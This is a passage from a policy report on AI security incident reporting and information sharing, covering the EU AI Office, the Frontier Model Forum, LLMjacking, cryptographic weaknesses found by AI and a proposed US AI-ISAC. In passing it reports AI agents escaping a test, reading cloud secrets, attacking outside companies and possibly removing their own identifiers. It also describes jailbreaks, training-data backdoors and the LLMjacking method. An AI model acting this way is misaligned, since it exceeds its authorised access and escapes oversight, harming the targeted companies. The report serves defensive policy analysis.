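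Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either lab broke the law, though some coverage already describes this as an investigation. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

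Outsiders can't easily tell what OpenAI has reported either. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but had filed no report on another incident, in which its agents used RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Independent researchers say the agents looked for a way to exploit a flaw there, but OpenAI says it could not confirm this. Euractiv also said OpenAI had not reported its agents' use of the German wiki, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, had said that OpenAI did report it. Both accounts are based on the same Commission spokesman's remark that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one of the outlets probably misunderstood him. A public list giving only the company and date of each report the AI Office had received would resolve this and reveal very little.

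The labs' answers go to the Commission, not to companies like Hugging Face and Modal. The Commission has asked whether the attacks hit organisations in the EU, and it could warn any that don't know they were hit, but the Act does not give those organisations a right to a copy of the answers.

### The case for stricter duties

Arnold and Llerena want labs to report the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, even if no harm has followed. They also want the laws to cover unreleased models properly. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, so outsiders know least about these models. They add that, without a legal duty to report, a company that volunteers information draws more scrutiny than one that stays silent. They would let governments pass warnings to vulnerable companies and allied countries, under rules that protect trade secrets.

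The proposal on theft is easy to support because model theft is rare and serious, the lab will know about it if someone tells it, and one short report takes little work. Arnold and Llerena don't propose a duty on the host, but the invented example suggests adding one. A cloud provider that finds an intruder on machines rented to a lab would have to tell the lab within a day, whatever the files contain, and could do so without opening them.

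Companies complain with good reason that they already report the same incident many times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes utilities telling a US government panel that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that European regulators, in their draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, also recognise the risk of "reporting fatigue". During a breach, filling in forms often takes time from the people who should be searching the logs. Officials have begun to respond. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would create a single portal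 for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other EU laws.

Duplication is a reason to merge the reports companies send to authorities, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring a host to warn its tenant, because these laws mostly don't require that warning.

Early reports can also be wrong, as Fireworks' and Microsoft's were. A company that fears regulators might draw conclusions from an early report will wait until its lawyers are comfortable. But several laws already handle this sensibly. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning needs to include little beyond whether somebody seems to have acted maliciously and whether other countries may be affected. The GDPR lets a company supply the details in stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident, and would allow relaxed deadlines for most events. That is fine for reports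 meant to inform policy, but it would be too slow for a company whose keys are in the stolen files, as the thefts of October 2026 showed.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. By the end of November, California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, a legal non-profit had also sued it, and the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents. A lab in that position will treat each sentence of a report as possible evidence. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report. CIRCIA goes further and bars lawsuits based solely on the fact that a company submitted a report. Congress has offered separate protection for information that companies share voluntarily, and the terms of that protection affect whether an AI sharing centre can work.

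Complete immunity would be too generous, because a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting an incident quickly. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs and emails available as evidence. Companies would still worry that a report could lead opponents in a lawsuit to that evidence. They would worry less about sending a private, factual warning to the lab whose files were taken, because the lab will usually find out eventually and will be angrier if the company didn't warn it.

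## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Leading AI labs share some security information voluntarily, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up this non-profit industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members fund it through fees and supply its board. The Forum was meant from the start to give companies a secure way to exchange information about AI risks, and in March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share such information.

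### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the kinds of information the agreement covers. The table's last column gives invented or recent examples of what a member might send.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples | What a member might send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine an advanced model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks (ways round a model's restrictions), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) | Prompts that get several companies' models to write attack code |
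| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them | Likely attackers, their routes in, the traces they leave | Network addresses of thieves who resell access to models |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human control | An account of agents breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 |

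Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. It also tested a simpler service first. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted the researchers at other members who worked on the same problems. The alerts saved those researchers some time, but the information was going to be public anyway.

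The exchange is confidential and open only to members. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine ways a member may use the information it receives. They include detecting threats, repairing weaknesses in its own systems, preparing incident plans and testing its models, and each must serve safety or security. Google may therefore use a warning from OpenAI to protect Gemini but not to compete with ChatGPT. This deals fairly well with the fear that a competitor will profit from an honest incident report. But the list doesn't include passing a warning on to a supplier or a customer, so a member would probably need the sender's permission before telling a neocloud.

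The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer.

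That may well be true, but outsiders have little to judge it by. The update doesn't give the number of items shared, how quickly members sent them, or whether any concerned an ongoing incident. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. But a yearly count of items in each category, with the typical delay between discovery and sharing, would not reveal anything sensitive.

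The Forum's latest project is a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking skills, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of tasks it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Software flaws already have severity scores, which help security teams decide what to fix first, and a lab that receives fifty jailbreaks from a competitor needs a similar way to prioritize them. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors reach the same ratings.

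### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May brief, the Forum argues that people confuse three activities. "Information sharing" means the continuing, voluntary exchange of knowledge before anything goes wrong. "Incident reporting" means formally notifying a government authority after an event that meets some definition, usually because the law requires it. "Incident response" means containing an incident and recovering from it.

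The Forum's main worry is that mandatory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing. If telling fellow members about an odd event triggers a legal duty to report it, the lab's lawyers will tell staff to keep quiet next time. The Forum therefore wants near misses to go through voluntary channels. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. People who don't think an event matters inside their own company are unlikely to report it to five others.

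The brief is less convincing on deadlines. The Forum wants incident-reporting deadlines to allow time for thorough analysis, because a company that must explain the cause within days will guess. But a first report can leave out the cause, as the EU's 24-hour early warning does. The Forum's members would have to file most of these reports, so they benefit from long deadlines and narrow definitions. Legislators should consider that interest when weighing the advice.

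The brief also doesn't clearly cover the message that customers needed most in the cases of 2023 to 2026, a private notice from one company to another that an intruder has reached the recipient's data. Such a notice isn't incident reporting in the Forum's sense, because it doesn't go to an authority, and it isn't information sharing, because it responds to a particular event. It could count as part of incident response, but the possible outside helpers the Forum lists there are lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies and industry bodies. The list omits the company that owns the lab's rented machines, even though that company may hold the only record of the intrusion. One table in the brief does include "affected parties" among those involved in a response, but it doesn't set out what anyone should tell them.

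### Whether news of a neocloud breach would get through

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, named the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to Congress on AI and the security of critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers as well as AI developers. Oracle is not a member, and neither is any neocloud or specialist inference provider.

The entry rules largely explain this. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum asks for evidence that a company can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, roughly, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year. A company that only rents out GPUs does not qualify. An inference provider such as Fireworks has a better case, because it certainly deploys models at scale and the best openly available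 models may well meet that definition.

Of the companies outside the Forum that rent machines to its members, SpaceX has the strongest case for inclusion because it also trains the Grok models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with "other frontier AI companies", which could include SpaceX. But SpaceX would take part as the developer of Grok, and the agreement would not require it to tell anyone about an intruder in its Memphis data center.

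CoreWeave is a useful example because four of its customers, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google, belong to the Forum. If CoreWeave discovered that an intruder had used a technician's account to read several tenants' storage, the incident would be about as favourable a test of the agreement as any.

CoreWeave could not send the warning through the Forum directly. It would have to tell a member such as OpenAI first, and its contract with OpenAI might require OpenAI to keep the warning confidential.

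OpenAI would then have to decide whether the agreement covered the news. It would if the intruder had gone after model weights, because the agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models. It probably would not if the intruder had taken only billing records. In the first few days, nobody would know what the intruder had done. The agreement may also not cover the weakness that let the intruder in. A technician's badly protected account endangers any model it can reach, but the Forum describes the agreement as covering risks "unique to frontier AI", and any hosting company could have this weakness. A cautious lawyer would want to wait for the results of the investigation, and by then the other tenants would have lost their best chance to replace their keys.

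Even if there were a clear match, OpenAI could choose to say nothing. It might not want competitors to know which of its unreleased models were on those machines. Leaving its name out of the warning would do little to hide its identity, because the group has six companies and four of them rent from CoreWeave.

If OpenAI did send the warning, Meta, Microsoft and Google could search their logs for the intruder and ask CoreWeave about their own storage. The agreement permits both. Amazon and Anthropic could look for the same intruder at their other suppliers. CoreWeave's remaining tenants would hear nothing through the Forum, and neither would anyone whose work Microsoft or Google had placed on the rented machines, unless those two companies had permission to pass the warning on.

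The agreement would therefore help the companies with the largest security teams but not those least able to find an intruder themselves. In the Fireworks breaches, neither Fireworks nor the three customers that traced thefts to it belonged to the Forum. The members could fix part of this by agreeing that any intrusion at a supplier that holds their models counts as a threat, whatever the intruder took. The Forum could also accept warnings from suppliers that are not members. Neither change would require members to let hosting companies into their discussions of jailbreaks.

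The agreement suits the incidents involving the testing firm Irregular much better, because the three labs affected, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are all members. The Forum also lists models acting without human control as an example of a capability of concern. The first lab affected could have warned the other two without waiting for Irregular to admit a fault to its clients. The published accounts don't show whether any lab did.

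### LLMjacking and the case for telling everyone

On 2 November 2026, Google instead published what it knew about LLMjacking, a spreading crime in which attackers steal access to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, produced Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Mandiant had investigated cases that year at banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents. The victims used several cloud and model providers.

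The thieves usually begin with a stolen key, token or active login. Some find keys in code that a company's staff have put on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They use the first credential to get into the company's cloud account and look for credentials with wider permissions. Then they run AI models at the company's expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never switched on the model services that the thieves used.

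Many thieves resell access through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and send customers' requests to whichever key still works. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling. One gateway charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with a bill of almost $1 million. Covering that bill would have taken around 16,000 monthly subscriptions, but the thieves leave it to the victim and so can undercut any honest seller.

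Thieves have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, they made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, more than twice the rate of requests on the stolen Bedrock key that Read and McCarthy studied. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to avoid the victim's controls, and watched the victim's billing page to track the damage.

Google advises companies to cap spending, limit each key to the models it needs, search their code for exposed keys, and treat any unapproved AI service as an emergency. Even a company with no security contacts can follow this advice the day it reads it. Criminals can read it too, but that does defenders very little harm, because a spending cap works even if the thief knows about it. The published advice also reached the neoclouds, inference providers and banks that the Forum's agreement leaves out.

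Other details stop being useful once the thieves can read them. If Google published a gateway's network address, the gateway's operators would move it. If it published a list of stolen keys, other thieves could use them. Yet providers need these details to find victims, because a gateway may pool keys from several providers and each provider sees only the requests made with its own keys. Amazon or Anthropic could use the address to search its logs, find every stolen key that the gateway had used there and cancel them all.

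A private channel could also be faster than a published report. Mandiant had been handling these cases for months before the report came out, and other providers could have benefited from an alert after the first case.

The Forum's agreement fits LLMjacking well, because LLMjacking is plainly unauthorised access to frontier models and five of the six members could act on a gateway's address. Google may already have shared such details with them. But Muncaster notes that the thieves also use stolen accounts to start up GPUs, and neoclouds are among the companies most likely to see that. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Nvidia sells chips to most neoclouds, so the exchange might reach them, though it was only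 a proposal at that point.

The Frontier Model Forum already sorts the results of biological safety tests by audience. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme that divides them into results for the public, results for trusted experts and results that a company should keep to itself. Information about LLMjacking could be shared in much the same way. Everyone would get the advice, providers would get the address of any gateway that resells their models, and each stolen key would go only to the company that issued it and the customer who owns it.

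### The open letter of August 2026

OpenAI published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on 27 August 2026, the day after its full report on the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, more than 100 organisations warn that attacks using AI will become far more common within months. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later reported more than 150 signatories.

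The letter asks security companies to share threat intelligence and tested plans for responding to attacks. It asks governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing and to pay for the defence of hospitals, water utilities and other essential services. It asks AI labs to give defenders money, practical help and access to their models, and to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and the developers of open-source software. The labs' cloud suppliers aren't listed among the recipients of these assessments, although some may count as security partners.

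One of the letter's requests is that labs make sure people can trace AI agents and hold someone accountable for them. This would have made a real difference in July, because if the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it shut them out. An agent trying to get around its restrictions might remove the identifier, so a lab would have to attach it somewhere the agent couldn't reach, such as the network connection.

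The signatories did not commit to any of this. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. A company could sign it and still withhold a breach notice from its customers without breaking any promise. The labs also keep releasing stronger models while warning of disaster, which John Gallagher, an executive at the security company Viakoo, compared to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). Many of the other signatories sell security products too.

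Still, the letter's signatories are a broader group than the Forum's members. OpenAI initially listed Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with Hugging Face, Uber and Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells inference on them. CoreWeave, Nebius, Fireworks and Modal were not among the first signatories, though some may have joined later. The signatories could be invited into an actual information-sharing arrangement, with a named contact at each company and a time limit for passing on warnings. A government-backed centre for sharing such information might be better placed than OpenAI to organise it.

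### The cryptographic weaknesses

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Every cloud depends on it. A serious weakness in a signing method could let an intruder forge logins on every cloud that used the method, even without a signing key like the one Microsoft's intruders obtained in 2023.

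*The New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government systems and spies on foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

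The labs replied publicly on 5 December but did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser partly agrees. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. The same-day reports of AI-found flaws in Linux support her argument. Cryptographic weaknesses are probably harder to find, but other labs' models are improving, and a pause at two American companies would not stop that progress.

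Secrecy is easier to justify for a flaw in a cryptographic method than for a flaw in Linux. A cloud company can install a software fix in days or weeks, but replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take years, and an attacker who knew the details could exploit the flaw that whole time. Anthropic could safely publish its attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, in July 2026 because nobody was using HAWK yet. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

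The labs also cannot keep such findings perfectly safe, since OpenAI's own agents read secrets from its cloud systems in July. That risk is a good reason to limit the details to very few people and programs, as the NSA reportedly wanted and the labs say they have partly done. It does much less to justify stopping the research, because defenders also use it to learn which methods are still sound and what to use as replacements.

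The Forum's agreement would not clearly cover cryptographic weaknesses that AI models find. Members could tell one another that their models had become able to break cryptography, because that is a capability of concern. But the agreement covers flaws in AI models, and the weaknesses themselves are in the mathematics of widely used cryptography. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore learn through the Forum that a problem existed without learning which of their systems to change.

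The NSA is a poor choice as the only outside recipient because a weakness that endangers American companies may also let it read foreign messages, so it sometimes has an incentive to delay repairs. Cloud providers can begin work without the full attack if they know which method to replace, what to replace it with and how long they have. The labs could tell them this in confidence well before publishing the mathematics. Some of those providers, and many of their customers, are outside the United States, so the labs would have to agree early with the government on whether foreign companies may be told at the same time.

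## The proposed US information-sharing centre for AI

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can admit many more companies than the Frontier Model Forum's six, including small ones with few security contacts. US banks, hospitals, water utilities and retailers all have ISACs. The Trump administration called for an AI ISAC in July 2025, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. The law that protects companies when they share security information was due to expire on 11 December.

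### How an ISAC handles a report

Most ISACs handle a report in roughly the same way. Suppose an AI centre had existed in July 2026 and Hugging Face had belonged to it.

A member first submits its findings through a private website, by email, or through software that sends data directly from its security systems. Hugging Face could have sent the commands that OpenAI's agents ran, the network address of the container they worked from and the name of their account on an outside storage service.

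The member or the centre's analysts then remove details that identify the victim and its customers. Hugging Face also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Sending it to every member could have embarrassed OpenAI, which was itself a victim. The analysts could have left the hostname out of the alert and phoned OpenAI instead.

Next, the analysts compare the report with others. A strange network address in one company's logs means little, but if three members have seen it in the same week, somebody is probably attacking the whole sector. If Modal or the storage service had reported the same activity, the analysts could have connected the reports, which no single company could do.

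Finally, the centre sends its members an alert with a label that limits who else may see it. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | May a lab pass it to its neocloud? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | No |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | No |
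| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Probably not, because the neocloud is the lab's supplier |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Yes, if the neocloud counts as part of that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read and forward it. A cloud provider that receives a TLP:AMBER alert can use it to warn its tenants, but a lab would need the sender's permission to share the alert with its neocloud so that the neocloud could search the logs from the infrastructure beneath the lab's machines.

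Removing names can also reduce sharing. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, told a conference panel that banks were at first reluctant to put their names on what they sent to the financial sector's ISAC, and that this discouraged others from sharing. She said members shared more once they could see who was sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The evidence that ISACs help members detect intruders sooner is mostly anecdotes from people who run them. In Anderson's best example, hackers linked to Iran knocked a small Midwestern bank offline in 2012 because it had the same name as a large one. Other members of the financial ISAC sent staff to get it running again. Their help was valuable, but it doesn't show that ISACs speed up detection. A new AI centre could collect better evidence by recording when each member reported an intruder, when the alert went out, and how many other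 members then found the same intruder in their logs.

AI could shorten the time between a report and an alert. But Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC, who spoke on the same panel, warned that members would stop trusting the alerts if automation lowered their quality.

### What the government has done since July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), to be set up by the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the office of the national cyber director. The centre would share information about AI security threats across all the sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

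On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, part of DHS, said the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo". According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he knew of no launch date. Officials were weighing several options for dividing leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. He hoped to design the centre well enough that companies wouldn't later feel they had to create a parallel group.

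A private group, separate from the government's proposed centre, already uses the name AI-ISAC. A company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should therefore ask who runs it and which government agencies, if any, receive the information members share.

In October, President Trump announced an AI task force that may take over part of the centre's job. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible role in it. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

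The task force has set up a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On 12 November, its members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. They adopted no rule. If the task force opens its own reporting channel while DHS continues with the AI-ISAC, companies will have the duplication that Andersen wanted to avoid.

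### Whether AI needs its own centre

The IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, thinks the government should use existing centres. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and it exchanges information with other sectors through a national council of ISACs. The government could already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels.

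The last point looks stronger now, given how long the AI-ISAC has taken. But the comparison with phishing applies only to attacks that use AI, not to attacks on AI models or to agents that get out of a test, as OpenAI's did. The IT-ISAC would also lose some of its standing, and perhaps some members, to a new centre.

The Atlantic Council is among those who want a dedicated centre. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a need for one that the IT-ISAC does not meet. Their concern is attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting text on public websites that they expect a lab to use as training data. *AI Integrity* cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models of very different sizes. A lab that finds such documents in a public code collection could warn other labs before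 they train on the same files. A general technology ISAC could forward that warning too, but few of its members could use it, and its analysts might not know what else to look for.

Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to set up the centre and include labs, hyperscalers and national security agencies. Excluding neoclouds would leave a serious gap, because labs rent many of their machines from them. If a security agency learned that a foreign group was breaking into the controllers that manage GPU servers, the alert would go to the labs, which generally can't see those controllers, and not to the neoclouds that run them. A neocloud that noticed the intruder first would also have nowhere to send its report.

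There are reasonable arguments for a small membership. Intelligence agencies share less when more people will receive the information. SemiAnalysis also found that some neoclouds can't keep their tenants apart, and those providers may not keep an alert secret either. But the handling labels are meant to limit who sees what, so the centre could send neoclouds the network addresses and technical traces they need to search their logs, and share the sources of the intelligence only with a smaller group.

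Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further and have the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that 16 sectors now have, including water, energy and finance. Under a proposal in a report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), CISA would be in charge of protecting both models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools. It would also help settle which companies belong, because a sector that covers data centres would be hard to define without including the neoclouds.

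The drawback is that many of these companies already belong to a sector. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral who testified to a House subcommittee in April, counted data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors. A hyperscaler could end up in three sectors, with three sets of meetings. Designation also takes time, whereas the IT-ISAC could start a group for labs and their hosting companies as soon as enough of them wanted to join. If the government still can't say when its centre will open, such a group looks like the better way to begin, even for those who eventually want a separate centre.

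### Eight telecoms rivals start their own

In May 2026, eight US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Comcast, founded an ISAC that the government does not run. Information Security Buzz reports that the sector had previously relied on a centre run jointly with the federal government. The new centre followed the Salt Typhoon break-ins at US telecoms companies.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Information Security Buzz that housing the old centre inside the government had discouraged frank exchange when it was most needed. He said T-Mobile's security chief had publicly acknowledged that carriers withheld information later found to be connected to larger campaigns. Krell also pointed out that CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff. His company sells security services, so he isn't a neutral judge of the government's abilities, but eight competitors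 paid for a second centre, which suggests the first hadn't satisfied them.

This counts against Banerjee and Aarne's proposal that DHS run the AI centre. Labs and cloud providers have at least as much reason as telecoms companies to be careful about what they say in front of officials. But a centre without the government would get less information from the intelligence agencies, which may be the first to know that a foreign group is trying to steal a lab's model weights. Industry could run the centre and invite the agencies to contribute and to attend some of its meetings.

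The telecoms model also fits AI imperfectly. Carriers own much of the equipment that intruders attack, so eight of them can together get a fairly full picture of an attack. Eight AI labs would still lack many of the logs, because those belong to their cloud providers.

### How experts ranked information sharing

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group led by researchers at the think tank RAND and the testing firm Irregular asked experts in July 2026 what AI security needs most. The group held structured interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. The experts ranked "information and incident sharing" second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness and put a free public collection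 of security guidance first.

The difference between the two rankings makes sense, because anyone can put guidance online, while building a sharing system that rivals trust takes years and a lot of legal work. But the organisers asked only 20-odd people, whom they chose themselves. The ranking also doesn't resolve the disagreement with the IT-ISAC, since the experts were rating the general idea of dedicated, trusted systems for labs, industry and government.

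Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, such as standards for testing and auditing, could bring Irregular business. RAND told its peer reviewers to look for bias. The disclosure doesn't list information sharing as a conflict. If anything, a system in which Irregular's clients share information with each other could hurt the company, since its tests were involved in incidents at three labs.

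### Why companies keep quiet

A company that tells others about an attack faces several legal risks. A customer could sue over what the company revealed, and competition authorities could object to rivals exchanging information. If the report goes to an agency, a regulator could use it as grounds for a fine, or a journalist could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Free-riding is a separate problem. Suppose that preparing a report takes an analyst eight hours and saves 20 other members two hours each. The other members save 40 hours in total, but the company that sent the report has spent eight hours and gained nothing, unless the others send reports too. Each member does best by reading everything and contributing little. Showing members who contributes, as the banks did, discourages this because everyone can see which companies never send anything.

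The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with most of the legal risks. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with one another. Indicators include attackers' methods, the flaws they exploit and the harm they cause. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The table draws on the Act and on two law-firm summaries, Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) and Inside Privacy (2026).

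| Risk to the company | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits over what it shared | Bars them if it followed the Act's rules | Lawsuits over the breach itself |
| Competition law | Allows rivals to exchange threat information for security purposes | Talk of prices, capacity or business plans |
| Release under the Freedom of Information Act | Exempts what companies share with the government | Leaks |
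| Use by regulators | Limits the use of shared information to punish the company that sent it | Facts that the regulator obtains in another way; foreign regulators |
| Loss of legal privilege | Sharing with the government does not waive it | Documents that were never privileged |

While the Act is in force, it would probably protect a neocloud that privately warned a lab about an intruder's methods. Reporting laws mostly don't require this warning, and the Act creates no duty to warn anyone either. The Act also doesn't override contracts between companies, so a neocloud's promise of confidentiality to another tenant could still block part of the warning.

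The Act covers some AI incidents more clearly than others. It plainly covers stolen keys and network addresses. It probably also covers an agent that breaks into another company, because it applies to threats to computer systems regardless of who or what causes them. Coverage is more doubtful for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, because the jailbreak doesn't harm anyone's computer security.

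### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renews it until 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding law moves the expiry to 11 December 2026 |
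| 8 December 2026 | House members introduce another stopgap bill that would extend it |

The first gap lasted about six weeks. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that officials and executives feared companies were sending the government less information about attacks, though nobody seems to have published figures. The gap also affected ISACs. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the November renewal resolved doubts about companies' participation in them.

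The February renewal applies retroactively to the period since September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helps a company that shared information during the gap, but it would not have reassured the company's lawyers in October 2025, because they couldn't know that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

Most of those involved want a long renewal of the Act. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), and the Trump administration also wants several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law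 stuck in Senate stalemate*). He will lose that post when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, and Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects Maggie Hassan to replace him. The stopgap bill that Matishak describes would fund the government until 19 March.

*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises a Senate proposal that would limit both large technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. The 2015 Act gives companies much less protection. Under the Act, a company that loses its customers' data can still be sued for the loss, even if it shares information with its ISAC afterwards.

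If an AI-ISAC opened now, labs would have to decide whether to join without knowing if their main legal protection would last until spring. The centre could write its own confidentiality rules, but these couldn't stop an outsider from suing.

### What ANCHOR-CI restores

Infrastructure companies also lost the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where they had been able to discuss threats privately with government officials since 2006. DHS abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped passing on its cyber working group's findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. On 1 July 2026, DHS replaced CIPAC with a body called ANCHOR-CI.

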